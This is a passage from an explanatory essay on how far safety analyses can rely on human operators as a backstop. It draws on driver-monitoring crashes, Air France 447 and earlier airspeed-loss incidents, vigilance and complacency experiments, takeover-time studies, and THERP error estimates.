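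A photograph from the same camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. To find out whether the monitor could have missed a phone there, investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone. The system recorded that he was looking through the windshield whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera was on the steering column facing the driver, so it could not capture an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

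The re-creation is strong evidence of a blind spot in the monitor, but weaker evidence of what the driver was doing. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone. The driver had also been drinking, and investigators estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver impaired. Ford had not designed the monitor to detect alcohol impairment.

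It is also less certain that an attentive driver could have avoided this crash. At the Ford's speed, the stopped car would have been in view for about five seconds at most, and another vehicle may have blocked the view for part of that time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to at least begin avoiding the car. But BlueCruise let drivers go much faster than the limit, even in a work zone.

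### What a satisfied monitor tells a safety analyst

In the crashes with the most detailed records, the monitor had no objection to what the driver was doing just before impact:

| Crash | What the car measured | Status just before impact | What the driver was probably doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain View | Torque on the wheel | None for six seconds, well within the three minutes allowed | Playing a phone game |
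| San Antonio | Direction of gaze | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Reading the navigation screen |
| Philadelphia | Direction of gaze | Attentive, high confidence | Looking at a phone while impaired by alcohol |

Each of these faults has a plausible remedy. Tesla shortened its timer, and the NTSB asked Ford to add up short glances and to distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, as European test protocols already encourage. But even a monitor that measured gaze perfectly would show only where drivers were looking, not whether they had noticed that the car ahead was stationary or were about to brake.

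A safety argument that takes credit for the driver needs an estimate of a different quantity:

$$P(\text{driver fails to respond} \mid \text{hazard appears and the monitor is satisfied})$$

A manufacturer cannot learn from the monitor's specification how likely a driver is to fail to respond to a hazard while the monitor gives no warning. It would have to observe how drivers respond to real or staged hazards during those periods. The crashes prove that this probability is above zero, but not how large it is.

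Inattention appears to be common. The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving with Level 2 systems that require hands on the wheel, in which drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share who were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by make. Both findings make it hard to assume that drivers follow the manual, though neither measures missed hazards.

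### Crashes that manufacturers never hear about

Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. These include any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or requires a tow truck. But manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about, and many manufacturers have no reliable way to learn of them.

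Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read a post by the driver on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after a month. Ford's cars sent it a lot of data about BlueCruise, but none that showed whether an airbag had deployed.

From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers, and Ford reported 35. These counts do not reliably show how dangerous each system is, because Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars transmitted, and most other manufacturers had no equivalent source. More than half of the 2023 models from nine other large manufacturers had Level 2 features, yet most manufacturers reported fewer than 32 crashes each. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

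Even a reported crash may provide little information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved nothing about the collision. No federal rule required it to, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped its plan to propose one.

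The reporting order also covers only crashes. Manufacturers do not have to report how many miles customers drive with these systems on, or how often drivers take over in time, so the database contains no successful takeovers to compare with the failures.

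## How often crews respond as expected across many incidents

NHTSA's crash database doesn't include drivers who took over in time, and collections of accident reports have the same gap. Investigators usually open a file because something went wrong, so they never hear about most of the cases where someone prevented harm. The Lion Air landing the day before the crash was an exception. In a collection of 50 accidents that a person was supposed to prevent, the person failed in all 50, whether people usually fail once in 10 occasions or once in a million.

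Hindsight can also distort judgments of how crews responded, because an investigator knows which of a dozen warnings mattered, while the crew had to work that out with all of them going off. In a review for the FAA, *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) caution that studies which grade pilots' actions as correct or incorrect tend to assume a rational person, unaffected by stress, confusion or misleading cues.

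To learn how often crews don't respond as expected, an analyst needs records of the same equipment failure on many flights, including those that ended safely. Some records of the failure that affected Air France 447 existed from earlier flights.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain left the cockpit with two co-pilots in charge. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, according to the French air accident investigators' *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012). The speed readings fell, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

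The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound at about 37,500 feet. By then at least two of the three airspeed measurements were correct again. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half into the emergency. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

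The loss of airspeed data alone did not send the aircraft out of control. When BEA investigators simulated the first minute without the co-pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

The cockpit displays did not help. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main screen that shows which way to steer, disappeared and came back several times. Sometimes when it came back it indicated a climb, at one point of 6,000 feet a minute. Later the stall warning stopped whenever the computers rejected all three angle-of-attack readings as invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. A pilot could easily have thought the silence meant the aircraft was recovering.

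### The response that Airbus expected

Airbus had graded a sudden loss of airspeed readings as "major", the same grade Boeing later gave to unwanted MCAS activation. BEA found that this grade assumed crews were trained in a set procedure. They had to notice that the speeds were inconsistent and then, if the problem threatened the safety of the flight, turn off the autopilot, the flight directors and the automatic thrust from memory, and set a standard nose angle and engine power. These settings keep the aircraft at a safe speed without a speed reading and give the crew time to look up more exact values. On flight 447, turning off the flight directors would also have removed the misleading command to climb.

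According to the investigators, memorised steps like these work only if pilots have rehearsed them enough to perform them automatically when they notice the anomaly, and if nothing else in the cockpit suggests a different action.

The training did not come close to preparing crews for an autopilot that disconnects at night in the cruise amid a string of messages. In Air France's simulator exercise, all three speed measurements drifted in the same way, so no alarm appeared. The whole scenario took place below about 10,000 feet, and pilots said it involved little or no surprise and that they expected to use the procedure. Airbus's own exercise introduced the failures just after take-off.

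When the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considered such grades, it assumed that crews had basic handling skills and the training to apply the published procedures. It did not examine the exercises that airlines were likely to run, so the grades relied on training whose content was outside the certification process.

### Thirteen earlier crews

After the crash, BEA studied 13 earlier flights on which A330s or closely related A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings in the cruise. It compared the flight recordings and the crews' accounts with the procedure:

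| Expected of the crew | What happened on the 13 flights |
|---|---|
| Recognise that the airspeed is unreliable | Four crews did not |
| Turn off the flight directors | The crossbars reappeared on every flight, which suggests that nobody had turned them off |
| Take over the thrust and set the recommended value | No sign that any crew did this promptly, and on five flights the thrust stayed locked for over a minute |
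| Set the standard nose angle | No crew tried |
| Keep the aircraft within its safe limits | All 13 did |

None of the 13 crews followed the procedure, but all of them kept the aircraft safe. Most held a normal cruising attitude or descended a little until the readings came back, which took at most three minutes and 20 seconds. That was sensible, but the safety analysis had relied on a different response, and nobody had shown that crews would reliably do what these pilots did.

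Crew reports from 17 similar events, including some of the same flights, help explain why crews did not use the procedure. Some pilots found it hard to choose a procedure with so many warnings. Others had no doubt that the speeds were wrong, so they did not think a procedure titled "unreliable airspeed" applied. The stall warning surprised many of the pilots who heard it, and they tended to think it was inconsistent with the situation.

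Thirteen safe outcomes are also too few to show that the danger was small. If crews had lost the aircraft once in every five such events, the chance of 13 safe outcomes in a row would still have been

$$0.8^{13} \approx 0.05$$

or about one in 20. The record ruled out a very high rate of failure and little else.

One event that BEA left out of the 13, because it had no crew report, seems to resemble the accident more closely. On 12 November 2003, after at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the control would go. Unlike the crew of flight 447, they reacted to the stall warning, which sounded several times, by pushing the nose down hard. For four minutes the forces on board swung between nearly 2 g and slightly below zero g. The plane's altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

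### Why the grade stayed at "major"

Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus about 16 incidents in which ice or water had probably blocked at least two probes during cruise. Nine happened in 2008. According to the BEA, Airbus concluded each time that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, and it kept the grade at "major". Under the procedure EASA had approved, an incident with that grade did not require a report to the regulator.

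Airbus had chosen this grade on the assumption that crews would cope. Because of the grade, EASA did not automatically see the incidents that could have tested that assumption. It took up the matter only after French officials forwarded a letter in September 2008 from the airline Air Caraïbes, which had lost speed readings on two A330s and was replacing the probes across its A330 fleet.

Airbus presented 17 cases to EASA that December and could not explain the sudden increase. On 30 March 2009, two months before the crash, EASA wrote that the events remained "major" and did not justify making new probes compulsory. According to AVweb's account of the investigation, work to fit new probes began on 30 May, two days before the accident.

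Crews had landed every one of these aircraft safely, and a modified probe might not have fixed the problem, since no wind tunnel could reproduce all the icing conditions found at high altitude. Those points supported Airbus and EASA's position, but the grade depended on what pilots did as well as on whether the systems had worked as designed. In three of the 16 incidents, Airbus itself had linked a stall warning to a pilot's movement of the controls. As at Davis-Besse, reviewers had seen part of the human response go wrong while the outcome was still harmless.

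### The criminal case

French prosecutors charged both Airbus and Air France with involuntary manslaughter. They accused Air France of not training its crews for iced probes despite the known risk, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines urgently or ensure that crews received this training (Newsday, 2026). In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

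The prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies, holding them solely culpable for the accident. It fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. Airbus said the decision contradicted the acquittal and the public prosecutor's submissions. Air France said that its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice" and acknowledged that a further appeal would prolong the process for the families. Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court. The French pilots' union welcomed the conviction and said it would be unacceptable to hold the pilots alone responsible.

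BEA, which does not assign blame, had listed the co-pilots' control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the events that led to the crash. A court can accept those findings and still convict the companies, because it has to decide whether their conduct contributed to the deaths. The 13 earlier flights are relevant to what the companies should have known, but they cannot show whether better training would have saved this crew, which is the question the two courts disagreed on.

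### Investigation reports from 2000 to 2024

Perez Gago assessed whether pilots had responded appropriately to system failures on transport aircraft, using final investigation reports from around the world for 2000 to 2024. The study, *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, is a 2025 MIT thesis supervised by John Hansman.

Crews of newer generations of aircraft responded appropriately more often. Crews responded especially poorly to faults in the instruments and navigation, the fuel system or the automatic flight system. Pilots handled hydraulic and electrical failures better than in an earlier study covering 1990 to 2000, but they responded poorly to instrument and automatic flight failures in both periods.

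Alert messages seem to account for part of this difference. Crews were more likely to respond appropriately to an electrical or hydraulic fault when a message first drew their attention to it. Messages brought no substantial improvement for faults in instruments, fuel or automatic flight. Perez Gago connects this with complexity. A failed hydraulic pump has fairly predictable effects, and a message can name the pump. A false sensor reading can spread through several systems, and the crew may receive messages about the consequences rather than the cause. Air France 447 and the two MAX accidents fit that description, but all three happened during the study period, so they probably contributed to the pattern rather than independently confirming it.

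Results in this kind of research depend heavily on how a study defines "appropriate". Chandra and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Roelen and Wever of 476 accidents from 1990 to 2000. The study counted a response as inappropriate if it departed from the aircraft manufacturer's procedure, even when the pilots had correctly followed different instructions from their airline. By that definition, 25% of responses were inappropriate in the oldest aircraft and 4% in the newest. All 13 of the crews who lost their airspeed readings and landed safely would also count as having responded inappropriately.

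These percentages also don't give the chance that a pilot will mishandle the next failure. Suppose a system fails 10,000 times and crews respond badly to 100 of those failures, a true rate of 1%. Investigators write reports on half of the bad responses, because those ended in trouble, but on only one in 100 of the 9,900 good ones. Their files then contain 50 bad responses and 99 good ones, so crews appear to respond badly about a third of the time.

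Suppose a second system fails just as often and crews handle it equally well, but its failures tend to damage the aircraft whatever the crew does. Investigators therefore report on one in ten of the good responses. The files contain 50 bad responses and 990 good ones, so crews appear to respond badly about 5% of the time.

This makes it hard to compare systems. A false airspeed reading leaves no damage, so if the crew handles it well, the event may never appear in an investigation report, whereas investigators will look into a broken landing gear however well the crew responds. That difference could explain some of the poor results for instrument failures. It probably doesn't explain all of them, since the effect of alert messages is an independent reason to expect trouble with instruments. The improvement over time for hydraulic and electrical faults is somewhat more reliable evidence, provided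 investigators did not change which kinds of event they wrote up.

### Malfunctions on ordinary flights

Pilots appear to perform much better in data from ordinary flights. A 2013 study involving PARC, a committee that advises the FAA, used observations of crews on normal airline flights. Chandra and colleagues report that malfunctions posed a threat to flight path control on 20% of those flights. Malfunctions were a threat in more than half of the major incidents the working group reviewed, and a factor in 15% of the accidents.

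Airlines have on the order of one accident per million flights. About 200,000 of those million flights would have a malfunction, and if the accident rate is exactly one per million, an average of 0.15 accidents would involve a malfunction. This works out to roughly one accident for every 1.3 million flights with a malfunction. The 15% comes from only 26 accidents, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but even then crews and aircraft together would have an excellent record.

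A safety analysis should not use that figure as the chance that a pilot fails. Many malfunctions on ordinary flights are small, and the aircraft would have landed safely even if the crew had done nothing. In other cases, backup equipment takes over. The calculation also counts only accidents, so it treats a crew that responded badly but avoided an accident as a success.

Pilots' reports suggest almost the opposite. Burian and Barshi (2003) screened 250 reports from a confidential NASA database to which crews can report safety problems, and found 107 that were relevant to how crews handled emergencies and other abnormal events. Crews handled the situation well in only 25 of the 107. They usually resolved emergencies they had trained for thoroughly, but their training covered only a small number of the situations that arose. Crews are more likely to file a report when something went badly or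 was instructive, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they handle a typical emergency.

### Choosing the denominator

These results differ so widely mainly because they divide by different things. A failure rate needs a denominator, the number of occasions that called for a response:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{occasions on which the person failed}}{\text{all occasions on which the person had to act}}$$

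With flights as the denominator, almost any crew looks reliable, because most flights never test them. Using accidents instead makes the crew look hopeless.

Counting accidents per malfunction instead of per departure can change the trend. In 1998, American and European aerospace trade associations studied accidents in which an engine or its controls malfunctioned and the crew responded inappropriately. The number of these accidents per departure had stayed roughly constant for about 20 years, while engines had become much more reliable, so crews had fewer malfunctions to deal with. If malfunctions per departure fall by half and these accidents per departure stay constant, the chance that a malfunction ends in such an accident doubles. The associations inferred that inappropriate responses had become more common per malfunction. They thought one reason might be that fewer pilots had started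 as flight engineers, a job in which they would have learned engines well.

For the airspeed failures, the right denominator would have been every flight on which at least two probes iced up, whether or not the crew reported it, but nobody had that number. BEA knew of several other events but lacked the information to study them, and the recorders on the flights it did study had not saved all three airspeeds. Many more crews may have seen the readings flicker, held the aircraft steady and never mentioned it. If so, the risk per event was lower than the known cases suggest.

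Researchers can now use flight data to study how crews respond to dangerous situations. McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* describes a project at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs a research centre for the FAA. The team searched five years of data from 30 million flights for stalls and cases where two aircraft came too close together, and narrowed the data to 16,000 flight records. They used each aircraft's own recordings to measure how long the crew took over each step of the recovery, whether the crew followed the prescribed order, and how much time remained to avoid an accident. They then calculated the probability that a crew would make a mistake or run out of time.

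This approach starts from the hazard rather than the outcome, so it includes successful responses that no pilot reported and no investigator examined. The team says that the industry previously had no broad measures of this kind from commercial flights, and that designers had relied on estimates and rules of thumb.

The method will be hardest to apply where safety analysts most need it. A stall or a near miss leaves a clear trace in the data and has a standard recovery, so a computer can find each case and compare the crew's actions with that recovery. A plausible but false sensor reading is much harder to find, particularly if the recorder stores only that sensor's readings. A new system has no flights to search, so its designers can only use the rate at which crews responded as expected to some older failure. They then have to show that the new failure will look the same to the crew.

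## Experiments on monitoring and reaction time

Experimenters create every occasion on which a person has to act, so they can count them all, which solves the denominator problem. Experiments also let designers study failures that no crew or driver has met yet. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1940s, first on people watching for something that rarely appears and later on people supervising a machine that rarely fails.

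### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrew hunted German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his "clock test", a pointer moved round a dial in single steps and occasionally made a double step, which the participant had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council.

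Researchers have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in a wide range of tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, shows results from three laboratories that presented about 30 targets an hour. In one laboratory, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%.

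Initial detection rates matter as much as the later decline. Even the best of these groups missed about 15% of the targets while still fresh, far more than the one in 1,000 allowed in the earlier worked example. Laboratory targets are often faint and brief, so these miss rates don't apply directly to spotting a fire engine parked in the road, but they make it hard to justify assuming near-perfect detection without testing it.

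Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decrement. People may become less able to tell a target from its background, become less willing to report something they are unsure of, or stop looking for a while. The remedy depends on the cause, since a clearer display helps with the first problem but does not help a person who is looking elsewhere.

### Why people miss more of what they seldom see

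People detect rare targets less often and more slowly than common ones. In a 1969 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed participants a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, participants detected a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms, so part of the effect comes from people being more willing to report a target when targets are common.

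That readiness is partly reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a doubtful disk is ten times as likely to appear when there is a target as when there isn't. If 36% of the rows contain a target, a doubtful disk is a real target about 85% of the time. If only 2% do, it is real about 17% of the time, and if one row in 10,000 does, it is real about one time in 1,000. A person who has learned how rare the targets are will dismiss most doubtful cases and usually be right.

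This may also explain some of the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that participants often report targets less as a session goes on because they are learning how often targets really appear. If so, rest would not fully fix the problem, and a more reliable machine would make it worse. Someone who knows that a missed fault could kill people should act on much weaker evidence, but false alarms also have drawbacks, as Uber's engineers knew.

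### Watching a machine that works

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, applied the vigilance findings to automated plants. She observed that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever proved too hard to automate. The operator also has what she called the "very boring but very responsible" work of monitoring a machine that was installed because it does the job better than the operator.

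She considered it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults, because attention to an uneventful display lasts only about half an hour. The experiments don't justify so strong a claim, since participants got worse at detecting targets but still caught many. But she was right that anyone who must notice a rare event quickly needs an alarm, and that somebody then has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

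Bainbridge also doubted that a person who only watches could take over well. Skills fade without practice, and an operator needs time to work out what the plant is doing. Workers who ran processes by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone taking over in an emergency gets no such preparation. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training.

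*Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a recent study for the US transport department, provides some support for the point about skills. It compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had stopped 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had stopped 12 to 24 months earlier. Knowledge of the autopilot and flight management computer seemed to fade more than other knowledge. The groups were small, time away did not explain all the differences, and a pilot who has stopped flying is not quite the same as one who spends each flight watching the autopilot.

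*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiment to measure automation complacency. Forty people flew a simple simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

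After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however the automation behaved. Complacency in this experiment therefore looks like a decision, perhaps not a conscious one, to direct attention where it seems more useful. That is a problem for arrangements like Uber's, in which the driver who monitored the software also had to log its mistakes.

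Not every experiment has found the effect. In a simulated air traffic control task, people caught failures of a computer aid about as well as they caught the same conflicts without the aid. But in a 40-minute simulated drive in a partially automated car, participants got worse at spotting hazards as time passed, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress.

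### When the failure comes as a surprise

People in the studies so far knew what they were watching for, but a pilot may have to deal with a failure while thinking about something else. Researchers distinguish startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, from surprise, a mismatch between what happens and what a person expected. Surprise matters more for diagnosing a failure, because the person has to abandon one explanation of events and find another.

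In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. All the pilots had just practised stall recoveries in the simulator. For the surprise version, the researchers told them that the practice was over and that they would now judge illusions of movement. Just before the stall, the researchers asked each pilot to look down at a chart and rate how sick they felt.

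| | Stall expected | Stall a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Began by pushing the nose down, as taught | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed firmly and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

No pilot followed the procedure better when surprised. Surprised pilots had to look up again, which accounted for some of the extra two seconds, so the drop in correct first actions is better evidence of confusion than the delay. All 20 pilots still recovered without approaching a critical safety limit, much like the 13 crews who lost their airspeed readings before the Air France 447 accident.

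An earlier, larger study found much the same. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues briefed 45 airline pilots on the stall procedure, then had them fly what the pilots thought was a familiarisation approach to an airport in Washington. A tailwind that rose to 74 knots in five seconds stalled the aircraft. Fewer than a quarter of the pilots strictly followed the procedure, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. The study had no comparison run with an expected stall, so surprise may not account for all of the errors.

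### Test pilots and airline pilots

Manufacturers rely heavily on test pilots for the evidence they give regulators, so it matters whether test pilots react as airline pilots do. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, compared eight of each in an Airbus A320 simulator. The average reaction times were:

| Problem | Alert | Test pilots | Airline pilots |
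|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear (a sudden change of wind) after take-off | Yes | 4.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Jammed stabilizer on approach | Yes | 5.5 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Blocked airspeed probes during the climb | No | 23.4 seconds | 42.6 seconds |

The two groups were about equally fast when an alert named the problem, but the airline pilots took nearly twice as long as the test pilots when they had to work out for themselves that the airspeed was wrong. The gap is large compared with the variation within each group, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a sample of sixteen Chinese men in one simulator can't establish a general ratio. The test pilots also had about 3,400 more flying hours on average, so their training may not fully explain the gap.

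A manufacturer could not correct for this by multiplying every test pilot's time by 1.8, since the two alerted failures needed no correction. The study suggests that test pilots are reasonable stand-ins for measuring how quickly someone acts on a clear warning, but poor ones when the pilot has to discover the fault, because test pilots routinely look for hidden problems. Boeing's early MCAS tests could not have revealed this difference, because they left out the sensor fault that airline crews had to diagnose.

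### Taking over a car

In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) judged that a formal meta-analysis of the subject was not possible. Research on driving is more uniform because many experiments measure how long a driver takes to resume control from automation. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. The average time in each test condition ranged from less than one second to almost 20 seconds.

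Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a phone or doing another visual task, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Averaging five takeovers per driver will therefore underestimate the time needed for the first, which is usually the one that matters on the road. Times also varied more in conditions with longer averages, so a slow average tends to come with some very slow drivers.

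Most takeover studies test drivers who receive a request to act. The drivers in the Mountain View and San Antonio crashes got no warning in the last few seconds, so their reaction time would have started when the hazard came into view. A volunteer using a system for the first time also has not had the months of uneventful trips that can lead an owner to stop watching it.

### An average inside the limit

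Response times usually bunch together at the fast end and trail off into a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe this shape. As an illustration, suppose half of all people respond within 3 seconds and the logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.5. The share who take longer than $t$ seconds is

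$$P(T > t) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t - \ln 3}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. The average response time is then 3.4 seconds. If people have 4 seconds to act, the average is comfortably inside the limit, yet about 28% of them are too late.

| Time available | Too late if the median is 3 seconds | Too late if the median is 6 seconds |
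|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 28% | 79% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 15% |
| 14 seconds | 0.1% | 4.5% |

With 10 seconds available, about 1% of responses are too late, which is more than the one in 1,000 that the earlier example allowed. Meeting that limit would take about 14 seconds, more than four times the average response time. A test with 20 participants would probably miss the problem, because it would have about an 85% chance of including nobody slower than 10 seconds.

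The last column shows that if surprise doubles everyone's response time, roughly as it did in the stall experiment, the share who miss the 10-second limit rises almost twentyfold. A modest error in the median can therefore cause a large error in the estimate of rare slow responses. The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that everyone responds eventually, but the crew of Lion Air 610 never used the cutout switches.

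### Which way the biases run

Experiments differ from real work in ways that distort the results, though not all in the same direction:

| Feature of a typical experiment | Likely effect on measured performance | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Participants expect something to happen | Too good | They are ready to act and suspect any oddity |
| Failures are frequent | Too good | People detect common targets more readily |
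| Sessions last minutes or hours | Usually too good | Months of reliable service have not dulled attention, although unfamiliar equipment can slow people down |
| Nobody is in danger | Either way | Participants may try less hard, but fear does not cloud their thinking |
| Targets are faint or brief | Too bad | Many real hazards are large and stay in view |

The first three are the most serious for a safety analysis, because they make the human backstop look more reliable than it is, and they are also the hardest to remove. Landman and colleagues had to invent a second half of their experiment to catch pilots off guard, and they could surprise each pilot only once. The effect of the lack of danger is harder to judge. The wartime radar operators had lives at stake and still missed more signals as their watch went on, so fear of the consequences does not seem to prevent the decline.

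Pilots probably react more slowly in real flights than in simulators, but the size of the difference is uncertain. David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University quoted in Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, thinks a response that takes 5 to 10 seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in the air. The article also reports flight recordings from eight rejected take-offs, in which pilots took 4.1 to 9.2 seconds to react. Without simulator tests of the same eight events, those times can't confirm Woods's estimate.

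The biases make experiments more useful for disproving an assumption about human responses than for proving it. If alert volunteers who expect trouble miss one fault in five, bored employees will probably do no better. But even if the volunteers catch every fault, the employees might miss some.

### Countermeasures with measured effects

Some of the oldest evidence on monitoring shows that breaks help. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline in performance. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. These results support rotating people through a monitoring job, although the experiments tested breaks, not rotation. Even the shorter driving stints that Uber adopted after the Tempe crash could last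 far longer than the 20 to 35 minutes in which most of the decline occurs in laboratory studies.

Feedback on performance also helped in Mackworth's experiments, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that warnings in an owner's manual are unlikely to keep people attentive.

Alerts can greatly shorten reaction times. In the A320 experiment, pilots reacted in about 4 to 5 seconds to the two problems that set off an alert and in 23 to 43 seconds to the one that did not. The problems were different, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the alert. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people perform better with signals they can both see and hear than with signals they can only see or only hear. The driving meta-analysis found faster takeovers after a sound or vibration than after a visual request alone. These benefits depend on the system detecting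 its own failure and on the alert not being obscured by a hundred others, as happened at Three Mile Island.

Training works better when it is unpredictable. In another simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar light aircraft. Ten practised in a varied order without knowing which failure was coming, while the other ten knew what to expect and repeated the same failures in blocks. In a surprise test soon afterwards that combined the failures in a new way, nine of the pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the others. The researchers did not test whether the advantage lasted for months.

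A more contentious remedy is to make failures less rare by adding artificial ones. People who first practise with frequent targets do better afterwards, even when targets become rare, which suggests that artificial faults could help. Bainbridge objected that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would teach operators to distrust it. She cited a study in which people with a computer aid did worse because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Her objection is strongest if operators never learn which faults were artificial. An employer who reveals each artificial fault after the operator responds would also be giving feedback, which helped in Mackworth's experiments.

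## Predictions of operator error checked against simulator crews

Laboratory experiments show how people perform in general, but a nuclear safety analyst needs to know how likely a particular crew is to make an error with a particular valve. Analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate these human error probabilities, which go into a fault tree alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves. Two large studies have compared analysts' predictions with the performance of licensed crews in simulators.

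### How THERP builds a number

The *Reactor Safety Study* (final version 1975) used the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) to estimate how often operators would fail. Alan Swain had developed THERP at Sandia, a US government laboratory. The standard guide to the method is Sandia's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Henry Guttmann completed in 1983.

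An analyst using THERP first breaks a job into steps, such as reading a gauge, finding the right valve and opening it, and draws them as an event tree, a diagram that branches into success and failure at each step. The analyst gives each step a base error probability, then adjusts it for stress, time pressure and training. The last adjustment is for dependence, because a failure at one step can make failure at the next more likely.

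Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worker has to reopen a valve after maintenance. The analyst starts with a base probability of 1 in 200 that the worker forgets, and doubles it to 1 in 100 because the shift is busy. A colleague then checks the valve. If the colleague would also overlook a closed valve once in 100 times, and the two errors are independent, the valve stays closed once in 10,000 times.

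But the colleague may see the first worker's signature and give the valve only a glance. THERP has five levels of dependence for such cases, each with its own formula. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine them into one:

$$P(\text{checker misses} \mid \text{worker erred}) = d + (1-d)k$$

Here $k$ is the checker's miss rate when working independently, and $d$ is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. With $k$ at 1 in 100, the five levels give these results:

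| Dependence | $d$ | Checker misses the worker's error | Valve stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
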